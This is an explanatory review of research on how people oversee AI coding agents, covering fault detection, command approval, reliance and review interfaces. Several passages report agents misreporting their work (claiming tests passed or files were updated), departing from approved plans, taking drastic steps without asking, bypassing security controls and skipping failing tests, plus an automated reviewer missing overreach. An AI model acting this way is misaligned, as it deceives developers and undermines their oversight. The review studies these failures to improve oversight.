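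| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, without testing a particular requirement | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not one that would expose the fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

The code that ignored refunds shows why a general check so often fails. A programmer can expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund for the same member, because the total should be zero and isn't. Rerunning the example that came with the task wouldn't expose it, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. To think of the refund test, she has to ask what the code could get wrong. Some participants left this to the agent, asking it to "check" its own work or to write the tests, and then didn't consider what those tests had missed.

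Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that people may mean by oversight. *Perceived* oversight is how carefully and successfully someone thinks they have checked, *behavioural* oversight is what they visibly do to check, and *effective* oversight is whether they find and fix the fault. Usage data, such as the interruption and approval rates for Claude Code, can measure only behavioural oversight. In this experiment, the programmers made extra checks in 92% of cases with a silent fault but fixed only 39% of the faults.

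Programmers' confidence was no better as a guide to whether they had fixed a fault. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they left a silent fault in place, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the fault than when they hadn't.

People's ratings of how *thoroughly* they had checked were somewhat more informative, at least when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen programmers fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was less useful, because someone who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more.

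Time on the task separated successes from failures more clearly. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But someone who finds a fault then has to repair it and retest the code, so some of the extra five minutes may have been spent after finding it. Time alone wasn't enough, either. Programmers spent longer on the class times (8.7 minutes), where only one fixed the fault, than on the refunds (6.1 minutes), where nine did.

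### What a failure teaches

After three tasks, the programmers saw how their solutions had done. They had fixed 10 of 36 silent faults in that first round (28%), and they fixed 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They were no more likely in the second round to go beyond the required checks, but when they produced evidence of a fault, they recognised it more often (19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15).

Participants checked better after learning that their work contained faults, but their confidence hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09. One participant said the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice could also explain the improvement, since everyone had done three similar tasks by then.

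A visible failure may also make people more careful, but a single success afterwards may be enough to undo the effect. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent faults (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

The second figure comes from only six people. The 95% intervals overlap, running from almost zero to 41% for 1 success in 11 and from 29% to 71% for 12 in 24. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive. People caught about the same share of silent faults whether the faults came before or after the visible failure in the same round. That comparison is weak too, because everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round.

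The experiment probably understates how well people check when a lot depends on it. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more on something serious. But the functions were short, and the programmers had the full list of requirements. A developer reviewing a patch spread over many files has more places to look and often no such list.

### Approving commands

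A user may approve commands dozens of times in a session, and each approval takes seconds, compared with minutes for reviewing a patch. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to run a command. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 995 of every 1,000 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer could approve 99.5% of them. The requests people see also aren't a random sample of what the agent does, because users can let some commands run without asking. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that did this.

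Anthropic contrasts this 97% with the plans Claude presents, which users reject 39% of the time. That suggests people still read some of what the agent shows them. But the gap may have more to do with how often people disagree than with how closely they read. Someone may reject a safe plan because she wants a simpler design, but she rarely has a view on which command the agent should use to list files.

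To measure detection directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through the session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran its automated reviewer on the same commands.

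| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 143 commands (13.6%), while the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only about 5% of those it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped just six more commands than the reviewer did alone.

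Detection was also lower later in a session. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through more than 50 requests may have been the kind who click quickly. Unless the timing of the command was randomized, we can't attribute the difference to the number of requests alone.

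Testers had little reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a database were deleted. Under the checking rule, a check isn't worth making when there is nothing to lose. Some testers may also have assumed that a test environment was safe to damage, and others may not have understood the command. The study shows that people can approve dangerous commands at a very high rate, but 13.6% is an unreliable estimate of what developers would catch in their own projects.

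Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but a model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own approval method, and those who kept manual approval may have had riskier projects. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

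Anthropic designed this comparison and published the results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default in Claude Code, so it had a decision to defend. In October, it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier post, the company reported that the reviewer had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went too far, usually because the reviewer misjudged whether the user had given permission. Users who read the request are in a better position to know whether they gave permission.

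### Does rarity explain the misses?

People who look for weapons in luggage or tumours in scans face a similar problem. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, first demonstrated it in the laboratory. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, their participants found about 93% of targets when half of the searches contained one, but only about 70% when 1% did.

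Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later viewed the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than the hospital's normal screening had. Detection may fall further when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

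Searchers might miss more targets when targets are rare because they become worse at telling them from harmless objects, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong evidence for the second explanation. Searchers needed considerably more evidence when targets were rare, while their ability to tell targets apart didn't change reliably. The increase was larger when they learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because this kept reminding them that targets were rare. Small studies tended to find larger increases, so the average may be an overestimate.

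Demanding more evidence can be sensible when targets are rare. Suppose a screener catches 93% of knives and wrongly stops 7% of harmless bags when half the bags contain a knife. Assume the evidence from bags with and without knives follows two bell curves of equal width. If only one bag in a hundred contains a knife and she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, she should demand so much evidence before stopping a bag that she catches just under half of the knives. But if missing a knife is 99 times as bad as stopping a harmless bag, she shouldn't change her standard. As with complacency, whether she is making an error depends on how much harm the mistakes do as well as on the miss rate.

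Rarity can't be the main reason the programmers missed silent faults, because the faults weren't rare. Two of the four patches that passed the checks on the agent's first attempt were wrong, and search researchers use 50% as their ordinary baseline. The programmers may have expected faults to be rare, based on their everyday use of AI. But fix rates for the six faults ranged from 8% to 75%, even though all six were equally common. In most of the misses, the programmers also never ran a test that could have exposed the fault. Unlike a luggage screener, who usually has the knife somewhere on the screen, a programmer has to work out which test will make the fault appear.

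The improvement in the second round fits the search research better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. Seeing the first round's results, or watching a patch fail its checks, may have affected the programmers similarly. To tell whether they became better at finding faults or just more suspicious, we would also need to know how often they reported faults in correct code.

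The permission requests are a closer match. Each tester saw one dangerous command in a long series of mostly routine ones, and testers caught it less often the later it came. But even when it came early, before they could have learned from the session that danger was rare, only about 17% refused it. Rarity within the session can therefore explain at most the fall from 17% to 5%. Testers may already have been in the habit of approving requests at work, but even 17% is well below the 70% of targets that searchers found when targets were present 1% of the time.

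A more basic difference is that searchers know what they're looking for. Nobody had told the testers to watch for dangerous commands, and some may have treated the request as a button to press before they could continue. Search research offers some support for this kind of explanation. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who rarely see a target start responding too quickly, but catch many of their mistakes if they can correct their last response. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute missed rare targets mainly to drifting attention. Either could happen to someone on their sixtieth request, and if the command runs as soon as they approve it, they have no time to change their mind.

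Even if rarity explains only part of these results, it matters for a delegator whose agent is improving. In the checking rule, $d$ is fixed, but it may fall as failures become rarer. Suppose the agent's failure rate drops from 20% to 2%, and the developer's $d$ drops from 0.6 to 0.45, about the same proportional drop as in the first search experiment. Her checks would find 0.9 failures per hundred tasks instead of the 1.2 she'd expect with an unchanged $d$. She might conclude from the lower number that the agent is better than it is. Whether $d$ falls this way for code remains to be tested.

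### The right result in the wrong way

Even a correct patch can count as a failure if the agent produced it in a way the developer would have forbidden. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected reports of agents that worked in ways users hadn't expected, leaving out cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task.

The researchers started with 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They drew up 23 categories of failure in seven groups, then used a language model to search the posts for examples, finding 6,623.

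| Group | Example | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | Keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Following instructions and plans | Departs from the plan the user approved | 26.8% |
| Misreporting | Says it updated a file when it hadn't | 17.3% |
| Limits of authority | Takes a drastic step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social conduct | Sounds more certain than it should | 6.8% |
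| Exposing information | Reveals customers' names | 2.5% |
| Gaming the goal | Skips the failing tests it was asked to fix | 1.9% |

These shares reflect complaints, mostly from coding and language-model communities, rather than how often agents fail. People are more likely to post about a failure that annoyed or surprised them, and they can't post about one they never noticed. The model also missed about a third of the relevant reports when the researchers tested it against human readers.

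Some of these failures undermine checks that looked sound. A user who rejects 39% of plans may be reading them closely, but the agent may not follow the plans they approve. One user complained that the agent "quietly does something else" after they approve a plan. Someone who reads the agent's summary instead of the code is relying on a report that may be false. One participant in a follow-up study had learned to look at the full list of changes before accepting them, rather than trust the agent's account of them.

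In that study, 73 experienced users each read about five kinds of failure and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Failures rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. Bypassing security controls was rated among the most serious, at 4.24 out of 5. If the ratings are right, $d$ tends to be lowest where $L$ is highest, and an average detection rate overstates how useful checking is against the most serious failures.

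But these ratings are opinions, and nobody tested whether users would notice the failures. Participants who said they had experienced a failure also rated it as easier to notice than did those who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Mittal and colleagues associate this difference with experience, but a simpler explanation may be that people can report only the failures they noticed. A user whose agent bypassed a control without her knowledge would be counted among those who hadn't experienced that failure.

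People also don't recall all the failures they notice. When the researchers first asked participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the study covered, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. Thirteen of the 16 people who later read about agents flattering or apologising too much said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often people recalled a type of failure was almost unrelated to how many recognised it from a description. A developer who bases her expectations on the failures she remembers therefore leaves out some that she noticed, as well as all those she didn't.

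## How often do people rely too much or too little, and what does it cost?

A developer can rely on an agent too much, by merging a bad patch, or too little, by rewriting a good one. The experiments on checking mostly counted overreliance, because researchers planted faults and recorded who missed them. To compare the two errors, researchers also need to know what the person would have done without the AI.

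### Answering first

Researchers usually measure reliance by asking a person for an answer, then showing them the AI's answer and letting them revise their own. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for these experiments. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their first answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong. Ideally both would be 100%.

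Suppose someone answers 100 questions this way.

| First answers | Cases | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | Switches in 21 | 21 |
| Only the person right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Stays wrong | 0 |

She ends up with 75 right answers, compared with 60 on her own and 80 for the AI alone. Her relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 70%, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. She under-relies in 9 cases and over-relies in 6.

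When only the user is right, she gives in to the AI 60% of the time, whereas she fails to switch 30% of the time when only the AI is right. Under-reliance still lowers her score more, because cases where only the AI is right are three times as common.

The same table shows why she does worse than the AI alone. She corrects 4 of its errors but rejects 9 of its right answers. To beat the AI, a person has to correct more errors than the number of right answers they reject. If she still switched to the AI's answer in only 70% of the cases where only the AI was right, she would have to keep her own answer in all 10 cases where only she was right.

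Researchers don't agree on names for these outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, lists two schemes with different names for switching from one's own wrong answer to the AI's correct one. One uses "correct AI reliance" and the other "beneficial over-reliance". The review finds little research on whether the field agrees on these measures or whether they are valid across domains.

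The definition of over-reliance can change the figures a lot. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) measured over-reliance in tutoring decisions as the share of cases in which people were wrong when the AI was wrong. When shown only the AI's label, tutors were wrong in 66% of those cases and participants recruited online in 75.5%. By that definition, the person in the example over-relies 80% of the time, because she is wrong in 16 of the AI's 20 errors, but she would have got 10 of those wrong anyway. People in the study who saw no AI suggestions did better on the same questions, so the wrong labels did mislead people, though in fewer than 66% of those cases.

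### Combinations of people and AI

The example also matches the average result of experiments, in which AI helps people but the two together do worse than the better one alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

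The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the papers. Their October run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| Combination compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 review, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

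Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one earlier experiment. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

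These scores also indicate which error was responsible. For every hundred hotel reviews, people rejected four more right AI answers than they corrected wrong ones, while for every hundred birds, they corrected 17 more wrong answers than they rejected right ones. So when people working with an AI more accurate than they are do worse than the AI would alone, they are in effect overriding it too much, even if they also accept many of its mistakes. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review left the final decision to a person.

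This doesn't mean that people should hand everything to the better partner. A delegator often doesn't know which partner is better until someone has scored both. An average score can also hide how serious the errors are. People may be worth including if they prevent a few disastrous errors, even if more small ones result.

The type of task matters too. Combinations did worse when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and slightly better when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. A developer who reads and then edits an agent's patch is partly choosing and partly creating.

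The poor average result may partly reflect how researchers design experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the review's 74 papers and found that most didn't tell participants how their decisions had turned out. In those that did, human–AI combinations performed somewhat better, though the evidence is tentative.

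The 2026 review supports the main finding with an almost entirely new set of studies, but it has its own weaknesses. Only 171 of its results, from 54 experiments, include the AI working alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and a second AI agent agreed with 83% of the inclusion decisions made after a full reading. Since the review includes only peer-reviewed papers, it also lags behind the newest models.

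In both reviews, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The true gains from AI may therefore be smaller than the reported +0.53 and +0.64.

### Consultants who followed GPT-4

A well-known case of over-reliance on a language model involves 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned them to work with no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. The researchers designed one task, a business case, to defeat GPT-4 by requiring information from both a spreadsheet and interviews. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the study, 84.5% of consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60.0% of those who also had the overview.

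The consultants didn't answer before seeing GPT-4's response, so the exact number it misled is unknown, but random assignment gives a minimum. At least about 14 in 100 consultants with GPT-4, and about 24 in 100 of those who also had the overview, got the case wrong when they would have got it right alone. If GPT-4 also corrected some consultants, it misled more than that.

On creative product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality than those without it. These gains can't be added to the losses on the business case, because the tasks measured different things. The researchers chose the business case to make GPT-4 fail, so it shows how readily skilled people follow a plausible wrong answer but gives little evidence of how often they get one.

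The study first appeared in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). GPT-4 is now out of date, and the 2026 meta-analysis suggests that the harm was unusual, since people with generative AI usually do better than people without it.

### Radiologists who misjudged good predictions

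Radiologists made roughly the opposite mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists an AI's predictions for some cases and, separately, patient information that the AI didn't have. The patient information improved their performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own readings, even though both were partly responses to the same features of the X-ray.

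To see how the errors interact, suppose that half of all such scans show a disease, and that the AI's estimate of 80% already takes into account everything the radiologist noticed. The right estimate is then 80%.

| Her own estimate | Right estimate | If she treats the AI as independent | If she also gives it half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 90% | 82% |
| 30% | 80% | 63% | 46% |

"Half weight" here means using the square root of the odds implied by the AI's prediction. The two errors nearly cancel when she and the AI agree, but when they disagree, both errors pull her estimate towards her own first opinion. In the second row, she ends up thinking the patient is probably healthy. These errors do the most harm when the person and the AI disagree, which is when the AI's advice is most useful.

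In the first version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The 2026 version still reports both errors. The 2026 meta-analysis offers some support for dividing the work, since combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison is exploratory, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

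### Trading one error for the other

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which people relied both too little and too much on an AI that combined several types of input. The AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. People wrongly overrode it in 20.8% of all trials, rightly overrode it in 9.7%, and followed wrong advice in 15.3%. They made the right choice in about 64% of trials, but would have reached 75% by always following the AI.

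As in the 100-case example, the two ways of counting rank the two errors differently. People rejected 28% of the right advice and accepted 61% of the wrong advice, but rejecting right advice caused more of the mistakes. The 61% includes people who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

The researchers also varied how they presented the advice. The simplest interface showed a single verdict, and the most detailed one broke the advice down by type of input and explained it.

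| | Plainest | Richest |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |

The richest interface mainly made people follow the AI more. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, this raises the share of correct choices from about 62% to 67%. The same changes would make people do worse with an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time. The gain at 75% also assumes that accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful. If accepting wrong advice were more than about three and a half times as harmful, the plain interface would be better.

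*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off using Schemmer's measures. People who had been wrong switched to right advice more often when the explanations included examples than when they only listed the important features. But people who had been right resisted wrong advice less often with these explanations than with none. The confidence intervals were wide, and the one for the increase in switching ran from 0.3% to 32.9%.

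Experts don't necessarily face such a steep trade-off. The quiz teams studied by Gor and colleagues adopted a correct AI answer 94% of the time when they had been wrong, and kept 98% of their own correct answers. The 98% includes many questions where at least one AI agreed with them. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time.

In about half of cases, the teams had no answer or weren't confident in theirs. They then accepted an AI's answer 96% of the time, and the AI was right in 73% of these cases. Accepting the wrong answers did little harm, because a wrong answer in this part of the quiz scored the same as no answer. In software, though, a wrong patch can be much worse than no patch.

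So neither over-reliance nor under-reliance dominates in general. When an AI is fairly accurate, people often drop their own correct answers to follow its advice, but they lose more answers by sticking with wrong ones that its advice would have corrected. When the AI is wrong on most of the cases in question, as with the consultants, over-reliance does more damage. The balance can also depend on whether people initially favour or avoid algorithms.

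### Advice and delegation

These results don't transfer directly to agents. A developer seldom fixes a bug before seeing the agent's patch, so there is no first answer to compare with her final one. She can also delegate and check the work, a third option that Schemmer's measures don't cover. Chiatti and colleagues asked students what they would do with a similar task in future. The students chose to use the AI and verify its answer in 59% of trials, to reject its help in 29% and to delegate fully in 12%.

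The errors also have different consequences. Someone who rejects good advice gets one answer wrong. A developer who wrongly rejects an agent may still fix the bug herself and lose only time. If she wrongly accepts its patch, other people may build on the faulty code before anyone notices.

Experiments with agents have so far mostly measured how often people rely on them too much. In the study of agent-written code, programmers left more than half of the silent faults in place, but we don't know from it how much time they wasted checking code that was fine. The claim that people hold agents back is about the losses from relying too little, and usage data alone can't settle it. It is therefore too early to say which error wastes more in work with agents.

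### As the AI improves

When an AI improves, people who take its advice lose more right answers to under-reliance. Suppose the AI in the 100-case example improves from 80 right answers to 95, while the person still gets 60. Both are now right in 57 cases, only the AI in 38, only the person in 3, and neither in 2. If she switches to the AI's answer and keeps her own at the same rates as before, she ends up with about 85 right answers. That is 10 more than before, but her gap with the AI alone has grown from 5 to 10. She loses about 11 answers to under-reliance and about 2 to over-reliance.

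With agents, the balance shifts in the same direction, but the stakes matter more. The table shows how many extra minutes per task the developer would spend if she followed each of three fixed habits instead of making the best choice at each success rate. It uses her original figures, including 35 minutes to fix a bug herself, 10 minutes for a check that finds 60% of failures, and 200 minutes for a missed failure.

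| Agent's success rate | Best choice | Always delegates, never checks | Always delegates and checks | Never delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Do it herself | 50 | 16.8 | 0 |
| 80% | Delegate and check | 11.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 95% | Delegate without checking | 0 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 99% | Delegate without checking | 0 | 8.9 | 28 |

Whether a developer relies on an agent too much or too little depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on her own behaviour. If she never delegates, she is right when the agent succeeds 60% of the time but loses 28 minutes per task when it succeeds 99% of the time. Never checking the agent's work is reckless at the lower success rate but sensible at the higher one.

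That holds only while missed failures take up fairly little time. If a missed failure would take up 2,000 minutes and the agent succeeds 99% of the time, then over a hundred tasks she would lose about 2,000 minutes on average by never checking and about 1,800 by always checking, including the checks themselves. But she has an 82% chance of getting through any twenty tasks without a failure, so she could easily think checking wastes time even though it saves time on average.

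## What brings expectations and checking closer to how the AI performs?

A developer who merges too many of an AI agent's bad patches may expect too much of the agent, or she may review its patches in a way that misses the faults. Showing people how an AI performs can correct their general opinion of it, and presenting it as less human-like can make them less likely to accept its work when they shouldn't. However, the developer would still need a way to identify which particular patches are wrong.

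### A confidence score for each task

She could use a score beside each patch to decide which to trust, if the score separates good patches from bad ones. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time and she checks every patch. With the original figures, this takes an average of 28.4 minutes per task. If a score sorted the tasks as well as delegator B did, she could merge the 80 promising patches unread and fix the 20 doubtful bugs herself, at 35 minutes each, which would reduce her average to 15 minutes.

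If the scores came from the best coding agent that Kaddour and colleagues tested, the 20 lowest-scored patches would contain only 6 or 7 of the 20 failures. The other 80 patches would be right about 83% of the time, which is below her 91% threshold, so she would still have to check them all. She could save at most about a minute per task by fixing the lowest-scored bugs herself instead of checking those patches.

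The quiz teams got little help from their AIs' scores, but scores can help people on other tasks. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment on predicting incomes, in which people did better when they saw an estimate of their own chance of being right as well as the AI's. A score takes almost no effort to read, but an inaccurate one can lead the developer to check the wrong patches.

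### Lessons about where the AI fails

Mozannar and colleagues also trained people to recognise when to rely on an AI. First, 25 people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs, alone and then with an AI's help. A program searched the results for groups of similar images where people had relied on the AI at the wrong times, and a language model described each group, such as driving on an uncongested highway at night. New participants then judged an example from each group, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and read the group's description. They repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

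| Who looked for traffic lights | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | |
| People alone | 78.5% | 5.4 |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 7.8 |
| People with the AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 5.9 |
| People with the AI, told on some images whether to rely on it | 81.4% | 8.7 |

The gain of 5.4 points from the lessons was statistically significant, while the smaller gain from advice during the task was not. The lessons helped even though everyone, with or without lessons, had already seen a card showing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of image, such as 90% with more than five traffic lights and 62% with one to four. It is less clear whether the descriptions in the lessons helped. People who practised on examples chosen by another method, without descriptions, scored 80.4%, compared with 82.6% for those who had descriptions, and that difference could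 easily be chance.

People answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5 did about as well with the lessons (74.4%) as without them (75.0%). One possible reason is that the AI was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so they had less to gain from learning when to overrule it. Advice alongside each answer seemed to make people do worse (69.8%), though that could be chance.

Neither task involved an agent. A developer could build similar lessons from a log of her agent's failures, but she would need enough failures to see a pattern and would have to start again when the model changed. People also pick up cruder lessons from others. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Such stories can make people more suspicious in general without helping them tell risky tasks from safe ones.

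### Thinking before looking

Another approach leaves people's expectations alone and interrupts them before they accept the AI's work. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. For example, people may have to record their own answer before they see the AI's, so that the AI's answer can't influence it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of these methods. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the methods reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

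Answering first is impractical for most delegated work, because if the developer has to fix the bug before she sees the agent's patch, she has nothing left to delegate. Before she opens the file, she could make a smaller commitment, such as writing down one test that a correct patch must pass. This would address the most common mistake in the silent-fault experiment, which was checking too generally. It is unclear whether it would raise her detection rate enough to justify the extra time.

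### Reviewing the plan

Many agents present a plan before they start, and a six-step plan is much quicker to read than the work that follows. A fault is also quicker to correct at this stage. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists planning with the agent as one of four ways developers oversee agents, along with setting limits beforehand, monitoring the work and reviewing it afterwards.

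Ghosh and colleagues tested whether forcing questions help people find faults in plans. They gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both exercises and a fourth did neither.

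According to the paper's summary, the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance most effectively. It had the lowest rate of over-reliance, but the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" exercise, not against no exercise. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks even suggests the opposite, with the odds of a correct judgement less than half as high after the assumptions exercise as with no exercise. That analysis also reverses the finding from the simpler analysis that people did worse on plans with faults, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. As published, the experiment is weak evidence that either exercise is better than nothing. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, but this didn't significantly reduce over-reliance either.

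Even a perfect review of an agent's plan can't catch what the agent later does differently. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares plans, logs and final reports from real coding sessions. In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. This isn't necessarily bad, since an agent may find a better way once it has read the code. Developers were also no more likely to change an agent's code later when the agent had strayed further from its plan.

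Developers can be misled when they rely on the agent's report to find out what changed. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the reports referred to about one action in eleven. A report has to be shorter than a log, but the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to match the plan instead of the work. One agent reported that all tests passed when its log showed only searches through the test files. A developer who approves the plan and then reads the report may find that the two agree, even though neither matches what the agent did.

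### Pointing people to the doubtful parts

People can read the log itself, but it's often long. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one, the user read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

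The researchers then designed a screen that lists what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each requirement has a tick, a question mark or a cross, and each entry links to the relevant part of the log. Another 12 people each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the new screen for four and an ordinary log for the other four. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

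| | Ordinary log | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new screen made checks faster but didn't make people catch more wrong answers. The two extra correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting good answers. In the checking rule, $c$ fell and $d$ stayed the same, which is still a gain. But people also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The ticks may have caused this, because they were based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a green tick.

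The sample is tiny, and the confidence intervals are wide. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves to verify the answer. That probably raised detection on both screens, and few users would take that much trouble every day.

### Better beliefs or better results?

People's beliefs about an AI and their results when using it can change independently. The new screen changed people's confidence but not their detection rate, while feedback in the silent-fault experiment did roughly the opposite. Both beliefs and results improved among the estate agents who saw charts of the AI's predictions.

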